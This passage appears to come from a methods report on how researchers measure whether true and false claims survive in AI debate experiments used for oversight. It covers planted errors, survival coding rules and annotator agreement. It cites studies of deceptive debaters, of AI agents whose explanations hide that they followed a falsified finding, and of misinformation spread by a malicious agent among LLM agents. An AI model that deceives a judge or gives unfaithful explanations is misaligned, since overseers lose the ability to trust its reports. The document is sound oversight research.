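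The experiment had no error-free version, so it can't show how often a ruling would misstate the same fact without the planted error. The adoption count is also uncertain. Human annotators reread a sample that included 15 rulings the scoring model had labeled as adoptions, and a majority of the annotators confirmed only five. Xie and colleagues' estimate of the adoption rate ranged from near zero to 13%, depending on which annotator's labels they used.

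Adopted errors are hard to count even when the planted wording is known in advance, because a ruling may quote an error in order to correct it. A program that only searched for the planted phrases reported 396 adoptions. In 341 of these, the scoring model classified the ruling as correcting the error, typically after quoting it.

This kind of error is also unusually easy to check. In another part of the same study, the researchers added two limitations, such as a small sample, to each key claim in the testimony, and models then wrote reports based on it. When the reports cited one of these claims, they left out both limitations 39% of the time.

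### Pairs of statements given to debaters

Carro and colleagues drew their debates from a dataset of paired true and false statements. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs for each. One debater defended the true statement and the other defended the false one. Each of the 100 debates also appeared with the order of the speeches reversed, giving 200 versions.

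One pair of statements about supersonic aircraft concerns US policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it supported exploratory research. Each statement fits a broader belief about the topic, and debaters had to argue consistently with their side's belief. The false statement fits the belief that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

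Like published fact-checks, these pairs identify which position is true but not which supporting claims are true. The broader false belief probably makes further false claims more likely, but the dataset doesn't record where they occur. The pairs aren't planted errors in the sense used here, because the false statement is a whole position rather than one altered claim within a speech.

Researchers could turn these pairs of true and false statements into planted errors. In a debate about whether supersonic airliners ever carried passengers, one side's speech could include either the true or the false statement about US policy as a supporting claim. Someone would have to verify the pairs first, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements and did not have experts check them.

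### Real mistakes can be harder to catch

The main objection to planting errors is that they may be unlike the errors debaters make. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may differ from those of a deceptive model or a model trained to debate. A deceptive debater would choose a falsehood that exploits the opponent's weaknesses and prepare an answer to the obvious objection. A mistaken debater may have misread the source in the same way as the opponent.

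In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) compared planted and natural errors directly, though not in debates. They studied a system that turns questions into database queries and writes answers from the results. The system scores each answer and withholds low-scoring ones. Some of its checks follow fixed rules, such as whether a number in the answer appears in the results, and others use a model as a judge.

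They planted eight kinds of error in answers labeled correct, 60 of each kind. If an error changed the query, they ran the changed query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new results, so the answer didn't contradict its own data. The fixed checks caught every planted error of the four kinds they were designed for. For the four kinds that depended on the judge, the score withheld between 70% and 90% of the altered answers, but it withheld only 43.7% of the system's own wrong answers.

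Another problem is that the score also withheld between 33.3% and 41.7% of the controls, which are the same answers before anyone altered them. The table compares each group of wrong answers with correct ones, for one kind of error that the fixed checks cover and the four kinds that need the judge.

| Source of the wrong answers | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Difference in points |
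|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong number | 100.0% | 40.0% | 60.0 |
| Planted: wrong time window | 90.0% | 41.7% | 48.3 |
| Planted: changed intent | 75.0% | 33.3% | 41.7 |
| Planted: wrong aggregate, such as a sum or average | 75.0% | 38.3% | 36.7 |
| Planted: partial answer | 70.0% | 33.3% | 36.7 |
| The system's own mistakes | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |

The last column is equivalent to D, with "shown to the user" as the survival rule. The score seems to separate right from wrong well on planted errors, but barely does on natural ones. Venkat and Anjali work for the company that develops the system, but these results hardly flatter it. A model assigned the correctness labels, so the figures for natural errors may change with a proper human check.

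The gap may exist because the planted errors came from the list of failures that the checks were meant to catch, and the system seldom made those mistakes on its own. More often it misread a question in a way the checks couldn't recognize. A debate study would have the same problem if researchers planted only wrong dates and figures, which an opponent with the reference can find by searching for the number.

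But planted errors aren't always easier. The bugs in Python650 were selected to be hard for GPT-4. Difficulty depends on how researchers choose the errors, so the survival rate of planted errors can't be used to estimate that of false claims in ordinary debates.

### Omissions and false alarms

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows how much the choice of error matters. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. The errors in his first version were so basic that the systems found nearly all of them. He then made the test harder, partly by deleting important information. In the final version, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

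In one case, Litvak deleted the details of a study's preregistration (a public record of the planned analysis) and a statement that the paper reported all its measures. These deletions didn't make anything left in the paper false, but a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing information.

Omissions create a similar problem for the claim table. Suppose B says in the control, "Inspectors found cracked bearings before the flood", and the edited version stops after "bearings". The shorter claim is still true, so the edit adds nothing to the false group. Researchers can still use the pair by recording whether A supplies the missing detail, but they should report the result separately from D. Some deletions do make a claim false, as deleting "to lorries" would if the bridge had closed only to lorries.

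Litvak also didn't measure false positives, or complaints about nonexistent errors. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and another version of the same model made 704 and caught 66 errors. Many of the comments that didn't match a planted error may describe real faults in the original papers, since nobody had checked those papers thoroughly. But a reviewer that objected to nearly everything would also catch many planted errors. Giving the systems the unedited papers would have shown how often they objected to the same passages before the errors were added.

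Debaters need the same test, because an opponent who challenges every date will also challenge the false one. The control shows whether the opponent challenges the true date as well.

### What the unedited claims can't provide

Litvak's papers show why it is unsafe to label every planted claim false and every other claim true. In Python650, each program came with a model-written argument for the correct verdict, and Recchia and colleagues report that experts found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments. Debates are harder to label because the debaters write new claims after the edited speech, and nobody has checked those in advance.

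The mistake can noticeably change D. In the earlier example, 75% of true claims and 40% of false ones survived, so D was 35 percentage points. Suppose researchers plant errors that also survive 40% of the time and treat all the unedited claims as true, though a fifth of them are false. If those natural errors also survive 40% of the time, 68% of the claims treated as true survive, and D falls to 28 points.

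The matched pairs avoid this problem because they need labels only for the claim that changed. With one such claim in each version, the difference is:

D for the pairs = (control claims that survived − planted claims that survived) ÷ number of pairs

Suppose there are 100 pairs. Both versions of the claim survive in 33 pairs, and neither survives in 18. Only the true version survives in 42, and only the false version survives in 7. In total, 75 true (control) claims and 40 false (planted) claims survive, which is again a difference of 35 points. The 51 pairs with the same result for both versions don't contribute to this difference.

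This estimates how a claim's survival changes when researchers make it false in that particular way. The rest of the debate can contain any number of unlabeled errors, as long as the researchers don't choose which pairs to keep after seeing the results. They can also run the same pairs through a debate and a consultancy to test whether the effect depends on having an opponent. Because the labels are known, the pairs can also help estimate how often a labeler is wrong.

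The result's relevance to natural errors depends on how hard the planted errors were to detect. If a false flood date survives as often as the true one, even though A has the reference and time to reply, the debate has failed an easy test. If the false date doesn't survive, a subtler misreading still might. Venkat and Anjali recommend reporting detection rates for planted and real errors side by side. In a debate study, this means also labeling the natural claims and computing a separate D for them.

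## Recording whether a claim survives

Survival needs a rule as much as truth does, because a claim can last in one sense and fail in another. B might repeat a false flood date in the closing speech after A has disproved it and the judge has stopped believing it. Researchers could use any of three rules:

- Retained: at least one debater still asserts the claim in the last round.
- Unrefuted: the opponent never disputed the claim, because they either ignored it or conceded it.
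- Credited: the judge's explanation accepts the claim as true or relies on it.

Under the unrefuted rule, even a bad objection counts as a dispute. If coders had to decide whether an objection succeeded, they would in effect be deciding whether the claim was true, which would build a link between truth and survival into the data.

### A second round for the bridge debate

Suppose the bridge debate has a second round before the judge rules, and the judge's explanation stays the same. A says, "Inspectors found those cracks before the flood." B answers, "Fine, the bridge closed in March, but the flood came a month later and kept it closed." These turns add three claims to the original six.

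| Claim | Speaker | Truth label | Retained | Unrefuted | Credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed in March 2019. | A | true | yes | yes | yes |
| The bridge closed three months before the flood. | A | true | no | no | yes |
| Repairs to the bridge cost £3 million. | A | false | no | yes | yes |
| The river flooded in 2019. | B | true | yes | yes | yes |
| Inspectors found cracked bearings in the bridge. | B | true | yes | yes | no |
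| Floods often cause cracked bearings in bridges. | B | undecidable | no | yes | no |
| Inspectors found the cracks before the flood. | A | true | too late | yes | no |
| The flood came a month after the bridge closed. | B | false | too late | too late | no |
| The flood kept the bridge closed. | B | undecidable | too late | too late | no |

The repair cost doesn't count as retained because neither debater mentions it again, but B never disputes it and the judge accepts it. The judge also relies on the three-month gap, although B disputes it and A doesn't repeat it.

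The claim that the river flooded in 2019 is coded as retained because B's last turn puts the flood a month after March 2019, which still implies a flood that year even though B has the wrong month. B's general claim that floods often crack bearings is coded as unrefuted because A refutes only the suggestion that the flood cracked these bearings.

"Too late" marks claims that the rule can't test. A claim first made in the last round is automatically present there, and B's final claims go unanswered because A has no turn left. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the debaters speak simultaneously, so neither can answer anything the other says in the last round.

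For the six original claims, D is +0.75 under the retained rule and −0.25 under each of the others. The unrefuted and credited rules give the same D, but the true claim about the three-month gap fails under the first and the one about the cracked bearings under the second. The credited rule can also count the three new claims, since the judge heard them, and including them changes D to +0.10. Researchers should therefore choose their main rule before seeing any results and report the others too.

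### Accepted claims vanish and ignored claims last

Both debaters accept the bridge's closing date, so neither has much reason to repeat it. If B hadn't said "Fine, the bridge closed in March", the date wouldn't have come up in the second round, and this true claim would have failed under the retained rule because nobody doubted it.

Instructions to debaters can make this more common. Rahman and colleagues told their debaters to look for flaws in the opponent's argument in the second round and to answer the opponent's critiques in the third. They also told the debaters not to end with a summary, where a debater might have repeated points both sides accepted.

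Human debaters also move away from their opening points. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, studied 108 public debates in which the audience voted before and after. For each side, they picked the 20 words that most distinguished its opening speeches from the other side's. Once the open discussion began, these words made up a smaller share of each side's speech. The drop was slightly larger for the side that won, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Words are only a rough substitute for claims, but these results give no reason to treat repetition as a sign of success.

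A false claim, such as A's repair cost, can survive because it isn't worth answering. The judge may then treat B's silence as agreement. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses a judge prompt that defines dropped arguments as "claims made but not responded to" and requires the judge to address them. With instructions like these, the judge could credit a claim partly because no one refuted it, so the two rules don't provide independent evidence.

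Coders should record whether the opponent conceded a claim or ignored it. A concession is some evidence that an informed opponent found the claim hard to deny, whereas silence may mean only that the claim didn't matter. In the bridge debate, the only false claim among the original six goes unrefuted because B ignores it.

### Matching a claim with later turns

To apply any of these rules, a coder has to recognize the claim when it comes back in different words. The procedure has five steps:

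1. Take one claim from the table, with its speaker and turn.
2. Compare it with each later turn by either debater, and with the judge's explanation.
3. Code each comparison as restated, weakened, corrected, disputed, quoted or absent.
4. Copy the words that justify the code.
5. Apply the three survival rules to the codes.

A program can't tell whether a claim survived just by searching for shared words, because opponents often repeat a word while challenging the point. Zhang and colleagues also tracked words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. Annotators checked 50 of these. In 26 cases the opponents were challenging the point, in 7 they supported it, and 4 were unclear. The other 13 weren't valid matches, often because the speakers had used the same word for different ideas.

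Hand-written text patterns did even worse in the Supreme Court experiment by Xie and colleagues, matching the human majority label on only 3 of 84 rulings. The researchers relied mainly on a language model, which had to support its label with an exact quotation from the ruling. A program then checked that the quotation appeared in the ruling. Step 4 allows the same check on a debate transcript.

For paraphrases, a good test is whether the later turn entails the claim. The table applies this test to A's claim that repairs cost £3 million.

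| Later words | Code | Does the £3 million claim last? |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The repair bill came to £3 million." | restated | yes |
| B: "A £3 million bill shows how bad the damage was." | restated, as a premise | yes, and B has conceded it |
| A: "Repairs cost over £1 million." | weakened | no; the weaker claim gets its own row |
| A: "I misspoke. Repairs cost £2.1 million." | corrected | no; the new figure gets its own row |
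| B: "Repairs cost nothing like £3 million." | disputed | no |
| B: "A says that repairs cost £3 million." | quoted | not on the basis of these words |

If the weakened version, "Repairs cost over £1 million", counted as the survival of the £3 million claim, a false claim would be recorded as surviving when only a true one did. A claim can also become stronger, and may become false, when it loses a qualifier such as "in a small sample". In an experiment with parliamentary testimony, Xie and colleagues recorded whether a report cited a claim with its limitations, cited it without them, or omitted it.

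Quotation is the hardest to code consistently. *AgentCollabBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents work together, counts a false fact as adopted if an agent cites it as true, assumes it or builds a plan on it. Reporting that another agent stated it doesn't count. But readers can disagree about whether a sentence asserts a claim or only reports it. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), the author read 27 passages as asserting something false, but an automatic grader marked 4 of them as asserting neither the false claim nor the true one. All four either attributed the claim to a source or ruled out a named value. A separate code for quotation lets researchers calculate survival with and without quoted claims.

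### What a judge's explanation can hide

The credited rule depends on the judge's explanation, which may not reveal what persuaded the judge. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports a small pilot in which AI agents assessed a medical image and later received a false finding about it. Depending on the condition, 66.7% to 100% of the agents that followed the false finding cited the image as the basis for their answer. In ten of eleven conditions, none of these agents mentioned any conflict with the finding, and in the other, 2 of 13 did. A researcher who read only the explanations would have credited the image.

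Explanations can also follow details that ought to be irrelevant. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked model judges to compare two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older kind of program. They kept the texts fixed and changed only the labels, which could be missing, correct, swapped or uninformative. A reliable judge would meet two conditions:

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

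E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

Here r is the ranking, X the texts, C the labels, e the explanation and φ(e) some measurable feature of it. Changing the labels shouldn't change the ranking or, on average, the explanation. The judges violated these conditions substantially. But meeting them would not prove that an explanation was accurate, since a judge could give the same wrong reason under every label.

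Tapwal and colleagues got more stable results when the judge wrote notes with supporting quotations and the notes were locked before the judge scored and ranked the summaries. A debate judge could likewise list the claims they accept before naming a winner. The list would also make silence less ambiguous, because a judge who never mentions the cracked bearings may believe in them, doubt them or think them irrelevant. (In the Supreme Court experiment, most rulings avoided the planted error without mentioning it.) However, asking about every claim could change the verdict by drawing the judge's attention to points they would otherwise have ignored.

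A judge can also repeat a claim without checking it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and a critic agreed or disagreed. For two of the five pairs of models, the judge checked the work much less often after a critic had spoken, and summarized the critic's view as testimony. Such a judge may accept a claim only because a debater made it.

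### Removing a claim and judging again

A removal test measures a claim's influence more directly. Researchers delete the claim from the transcript, ask for a new verdict, and compare it with the verdict on the full version. For a model that reports probabilities, they can use a score described in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), adapted here to a debate:

s(c) = log p(v | T) − log p(v | T without c)

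where c is the claim, v the original verdict and T the transcript. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being right after reading the whole bridge debate. If deleting the three-month gap lowers this to 60%, the gap scores 0.41, using natural logarithms. If deleting the repair cost lowers it only to 89%, the cost scores 0.01. The judge's explanation credits both claims, but only the gap has much effect on the verdict.

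A claim can influence a verdict even if the judge rejects it. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a judge held two exposed falsehoods against the debater who defended the right answer. Deleting a falsehood like that would probably have changed the verdict. A removal score therefore can't replace the credited code, but it can show whether a credited claim affected the verdict.

The test has other weaknesses, several of which *ContextCite* (2024) describes for a similar method. If two sentences give the same information, deleting either one may have no effect. In the bridge debate, "three months before the flood" settles the question even without the date in March, so both claims could score near zero when deleted separately. B's concession repeats the date, so researchers would need to delete it there too. But B's next words, "the flood came a month later", make little sense without the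 date. A judge who already knew about the bridge might not need either claim.

Judging twice also creates practical problems. A model may change its verdict on an identical transcript, so researchers need to run it several times on each version. Human judges can't forget a claim they have read, so different people need to judge each version.

Missing results can also bias the comparison. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a program discarded an item whenever it couldn't read a model judge's response. By the first round of debate, it had discarded 277 of 600 items. Of these, 31.1% had been close calls before the debate, compared with 3.7% of the items it kept. A removal test with the same policy would lose many of the debates where deleting a claim was most likely to matter.

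Some experiments remove whole parts of a debate. When *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* dropped the rebuttals and showed judges only the opening positions, the judges' performance didn't measurably change. Whether a claim appeared in the last round therefore seems to have mattered little to the verdicts in that setting. However, the judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so rebuttals may matter more when the evidence is hidden. Khan and colleagues' comparison of quotations and arguments is another experiment of this kind. Removing whole parts of a debate can show which kinds of speech help a judge, but not which individual claims do.

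### DelibTrace and the loss of supplied facts

The most detailed study of how claims survive across rounds, *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers discussion rather than debate. Its framework, DelibTrace, gives facts to a group of AI agents and tracks which facts the agents still state after each round.

The dataset has 710 ethical disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news articles, each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 split each text into atomic facts, merged or removed some, and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone understood or answered the question. Ethics cases averaged 11.8 facts, 7.6 of them critical, and news cases averaged 15.8, 8.2 of them critical. GPT-5 then grouped the facts into four overlapping sets, so that each agent had only part of the evidence. Each agent also began with an assigned answer.

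The agents first wrote posts that stated all their facts. In each of three rounds, they read other agents' posts and updated their own, and they were told to keep their facts as far as possible. Wan and colleagues compared a fully connected communication structure, in which every agent read every other agent's posts, with a tree and a chain, in which agents read only their neighbors' posts.

After each round, GPT-5 matched the posts against the list of facts. It accepted paraphrases but rejected partial matches. The researchers measured retention with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

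J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| ÷ |X ∪ Y|

For the whole group, X is the set of facts the agents received and Y is the set they still state. GPT-5 could match only facts on the original list, and at least one agent had received each of those, so the index is the share of facts that at least one agent still states. The index is harder to interpret for individual agents. An agent that starts with four facts, drops one and picks up two from others scores 3 ÷ 6, or 50%, although it has kept 75% of its own facts.

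The table shows the share of critical facts that the group still stated after three rounds of discussion. Before the discussion, that share was at least 99.8% in every case.

| Model | Ethics: full | Ethics: tree | Ethics: chain | News: full | News: tree | News: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 35.3% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 61.9% | 63.2% |
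| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 77.2% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.2% | 70.9% |

Wan and colleagues summarize this as a loss of up to 72% of critical facts. That figure comes from GPT-4.1, while the other two models lost between 22 and 38 percentage points. GPT-4.1 may have lost more because it writes more briefly. When asked to describe 100 news articles, it averaged 87 words per summary, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

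Rewriting alone explains only part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts on the news cases without reading anyone else's, the share of critical facts they kept fell by 19.2 points in three rounds, compared with 67.8 points in the fully connected discussion. The lost facts tended to be more specific than those that remained. Such omissions can mislead even when nobody says anything false. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining after three rounds gave a misleading picture of the original in 64.5% of ethics cases and 58.4% of news cases.

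Three people checked parts of the pipeline. They agreed with GPT-5 on which of two facts was critical 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They gave the expected answer 90.0% of the time when identifying which two of four facts a post mentioned, and 98.0% of the time when identifying the post's stance. These results support the stance labels well but the critical labels only moderately. The check on posts appears to test how faithfully agents expressed the facts they had received, so it is weaker evidence about matching in the third round, where a fact may have been shortened to half a clause.

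The agents in DelibTrace weren't trying to defeat an opponent or persuade a judge. Facts might last longer in a debate, because a debater has a reason to repeat useful facts and an opponent has a reason to bring up whatever the debater leaves out. DelibTrace also treats all the supplied facts as true, so its main experiment has no false claims to compare them with and can't give a value for D.

### One agent with false information

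Another experiment did add false claims. GPT-5 wrote a plausible piece of misinformation about each news article. One agent received it as evidence, while the others received true facts and the opposite answer. All the agents used GPT-4.1 and could read each other's posts. When given the complete article, GPT-4.1 identified every piece of misinformation, so the agents together had the evidence to reject it.

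The misinformation still appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, and 37.4% of the normal agents included it in their conclusions. Of the groups in which it appeared early, only 12.6% later removed it. The groups retained 19.3% of critical facts, which Wan and colleagues compare with 46.5% without the malicious agent. But their main results give 46.5% for ethics cases and 32.2% for news cases. Compared with the news figure, the drop is about 13 points instead of 27.

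The 58.9% and 19.3% figures come from different matching rules, so they don't show that false claims survive better than true ones. A true fact counted as surviving only if the post fully supported it, while misinformation counted even if the post contained only part of it. A vague remark could therefore be enough for a false claim to count as surviving, but not a true one.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the claim spread because it was false or because a dissenting agent kept pressing it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that dissent matters. In its discussions, agents that disagreed with a misinformed agent had switched to that agent's answer by the next turn in 10% to 32% of cases. When the dissenting agent had not received misinformation, they switched in 26% to 71% of cases. Within each task, misinformed agents were less persuasive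 than other dissenters. These figures measure changes in answers rather than the spread of single claims. To test claims, researchers could run each discussion twice, giving one agent a false claim in the first run and a true claim that no other agent has in the second, and apply the same matching rule to both.

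## Measuring agreement between annotators

Coding survival takes judgment, and so does every earlier step, from splitting the transcript to labeling its claims. To find out how far the results depend on who did the work, researchers have two or more annotators do it separately and compare the results. They need to measure agreement on four questions:

- Boundaries: where does one claim end and the next begin?
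- Checkability: could evidence settle the claim?
- Truth: does the reference support the claim, contradict it or do neither?
- Survival: did the claim last, under the stated rule?

A single figure for all four would be hard to interpret, because two annotators could agree on every date in the bridge debate and still disagree about whether "three months before the flood" is a separate claim.

### Kappa and alpha

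Raw agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way, can be high by chance. If both mark nearly everything true, they will usually match even if neither reads the reference. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement we would expect if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

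Cohen's kappa suits two annotators who both label every claim, and Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − Do ÷ De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement we would expect if someone shuffled all the labels among the claims. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if each labels only some of the claims. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others, which makes sense for ordered labels. If one survival coder writes "restated", another who writes "weakened" has made a smaller mistake than one who writes "disputed".

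### A hundred claims, mostly true

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 claims.

| | Annotator 2: true | Annotator 2: false |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: true | 85 | 5 |
| Annotator 1: false | 5 | 5 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 claims, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.90. Each annotator marks 90 claims true and 10 false, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same, at 0.45.

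If the 90 agreements had been 45 true and 45 false, Pe would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect with real data. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those 53 were "yes" ratings. Altering the data to balance the ratings, while keeping the raw agreement the same, raised kappa to 0.77.

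Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some treat it as a defect. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the paradox becomes noticeable once one label covers more than about 60% of the items, and that an alternative, AC1, hardly changes with the mix of labels. For the 100 claims above, AC1 would be 0.88, which looks reassuring.

For a study of D, the lower figure is the better warning, because the false group needs to contain the right claims. We can measure agreement on one label by taking all the times either annotator used it and asking how often the other annotator did too:

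agreement on "false" = (2 × 5) ÷ (2 × 5 + 5 + 5) = 0.50

The same calculation for "true" gives 170 ÷ 180, or 0.94, but when one annotator calls a claim false, the other agrees only half the time.

That can change the result substantially. Suppose 64 of the 85 claims that both annotators call true survive, along with 2 of the 5 that both call false. In the worst case, all five claims that only Annotator 1 calls false survive, and the five that only Annotator 2 calls false do not. D is then 1 percentage point with Annotator 1's labels and 57 with Annotator 2's. Most of this gap comes from the false claims, whose survival rate is 70% with Annotator 1's labels and 20% with Annotator 2's. The survival rate of true claims differs by less than 6 points.

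When there are more than two labels, an overall kappa can hide poor agreement on one of them, so *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking each label's kappa separately. In a debate study, this check is as important for "undecidable" as it is for "false".

### Two lists of claims

Kappa needs a fixed list of items, but two annotators who extract claims from the same transcript produce different lists. Someone has to match the lists before counting agreements. Even then, no one has counted the claims that both annotators decided not to write down.

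Radiologists have the same problem, because they report the lesions they find and not the places where they find nothing. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, studied 84 children whose scans two radiologists had read independently. A third radiologist matched the findings and counted 249 distinct lesions, of which both readers had reported 173. Entering zero for the places that both considered normal gives a kappa of −0.129, as if the readers had agreed less than chance. If the number of such places is very large, kappa approaches a simpler formula:

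K = 2d ÷ (b + c + 2d)

Here d is the number of findings both readers reported, and b and c are the numbers only one reported. For the scans, K is 0.820. The calculation is the same as for agreement on "false" above, but here it estimates agreement beyond chance. Carpentier and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. The bound may be loose for debates, because a short speech has far fewer possible claims than a body has places for lesions.

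They also show that coarse counting inflates agreement. When they asked only whether each reader had found any lesion in a child, kappa rose to 0.919. Counting two annotators as agreeing whenever both found at least one claim in a sentence would have the same effect.

Krippendorff's alpha has a version for unitizing (dividing continuous text into units) that compares the stretches of text annotators mark. It suits claims that correspond to separate passages. Atomic claims are often rewritten from overlapping parts of the text, so matching them by meaning usually works better.

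*Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) measured agreement on atomic facts extracted from German administrative documents. To compare two lists of facts, a program scored how similar in meaning each fact in one list was to each fact in the other, found the best one-to-one assignment and discarded weak matches. The measure of agreement was the Jaccard index, the share of all distinct facts that appear in both lists. Agreement between people, between models, and between people and models remained highly variable, even after several revisions of detailed guidelines. Much of the disagreement was over how finely to split conditions and sentences joined by "and". Only three documents had two human annotators, so the result for agreement between people is tentative.

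Suppose one annotator splits A's sentence about the bridge into the usual three claims, and another combines the closing date and the three-month gap into one claim. Under strict matching, only the repair cost appears in both lists. K is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.40, and the Jaccard index is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25, although both annotators understood A in the same way. A study should therefore report which measure it used and how close two claims had to be to match.

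After measuring agreement on boundaries, researchers should settle on one list of claims and have every annotator label the truth of each one. If they compared truth labels only on the claims that matched, they would probably select the clearest claims, and agreement would look too high.

### Agreement figures from published studies

*Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) reports how well annotators agreed on the checkability of sentences from political television. Eighty volunteers sorted 6,304 subtitle sentences into seven categories, such as quantities, predictions, causal claims and "not a claim". Alpha is a suitable measure here because each volunteer saw only some of the sentences, and its value was 0.46.

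The researchers then reduced the categories to two, claim and non-claim. Alpha rose to 0.70 when they counted only quantities as claims and left out predictions and personal experience. It was 0.53 when they also counted predictions, laws and causal claims. They chose the broader definition because fact-checkers didn't want to miss claims. A debate study should do the same, since the narrower definition would exclude causal claims such as "the flood closed the bridge".

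*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) measured agreement on truth labels by having a second group of annotators recheck 100 claims from published fact-checks. The four possible verdicts were supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The second group gathered its own evidence from the web but worked from claims that had already been extracted, so the result doesn't cover agreement on claim boundaries. Agreement was 0.619 on a version of kappa that assumes every label is equally likely by chance, which with four labels corresponds to raw agreement of about 71%. Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for most of the claims being refuted, was 0.503 for the same labels.

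Agreement can be harder to reach on events and debates. In *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (2021), three annotators compared sentences from event transcripts with claims that fact-checkers had already verified. Fleiss' kappa was 0.420 for the verdict that the verified claim implied for each sentence.

Survival labels have fewer precedents. The closest is *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which codes what happens to a chatbot's claim after a user disagrees with it. Two experts labeled 100 responses, with a kappa of 0.54 across four possible outcomes. Where the experts agreed, a model using the same codebook matched them on only 44.9% of responses. The match rate rose to 85.2% when the only question was whether the chatbot kept or dropped the claim.

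*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares arguments in essays by people and language models, and reports both raw agreement and kappa. Two of the researchers judged how much the main arguments of 100 pairs overlapped, which is similar to deciding whether a later turn restates a claim. They also labeled 83 paragraphs by role in the argument, such as support or rebuttal, and by mode of writing, such as narration.

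| Study | Task | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konstantinovskiy and colleagues | Type of sentence, seven categories | not given | α = 0.46 |
| Konstantinovskiy and colleagues | Claim or non-claim, two definitions | not given | α = 0.70 or 0.53 |
| Schlichtkrull and colleagues | Verdict on a claim, four labels | about 71% (implied) | κ = 0.619 (equal chance) or 0.503 (Fleiss) |
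| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | Outcome of a disputed claim, four labels | not given | κ = 0.54 |
| *Argument Collapse* | Overlap of two arguments, four labels | 72% | κ = 0.61 |
| *Argument Collapse* | Overlap of two arguments, two labels | 90% | κ = 0.80 |
| *Argument Collapse* | Role of a paragraph in the argument | 54.2% | κ = 0.49 |
| *Argument Collapse* | Mode of writing | 84.1% | κ = 0.49 |

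The last two rows show why these values aren't interchangeable. Kappa is the same, but the annotators agreed on 84% of paragraphs for mode of writing and 54% for role. The kappa formula implies that agreement by chance was about 69% for mode of writing, where most paragraphs were plain argumentation, and only 10% for role. Paragraphs could also have several roles, and the annotators had to match on all of them.

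Agreement on overlap rises from 0.61 to 0.80 when the researchers merge the four labels into two, though the annotations stay the same. They combined "equivalent" with "strong overlap", and "weak overlap" with "different", which removed disagreements between the labels in each pair. Reporting 0.80 is reasonable if the analysis uses only the merged labels, as theirs mostly did, but it would be misleading for a study that relied on all four.

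Fixed thresholds therefore don't help much. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common standard for strong agreement and notes that many texts recommend 0.80. Even if annotators reach a kappa of 0.60 on truth labels for a balanced set of claims, their labels for the few false claims in an ordinary debate could still be too doubtful.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

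Two annotators can agree on a label and both be wrong, even when kappa is 1. They may have relied on the same outdated news story, followed the same instruction to mark unsupported claims false, or read B's claims too harshly because they knew that B had the wrong position.

Checking only the items where a model disagrees with the annotators can miss annotation errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a review of 46 items on which o3-mini or GPT-4o had disagreed with human annotations. The human label was wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 disagreements and 13 of GPT-4o's 31. The researchers point out that annotators may also have been wrong where the models agreed with them, and the review didn't cover those cases.

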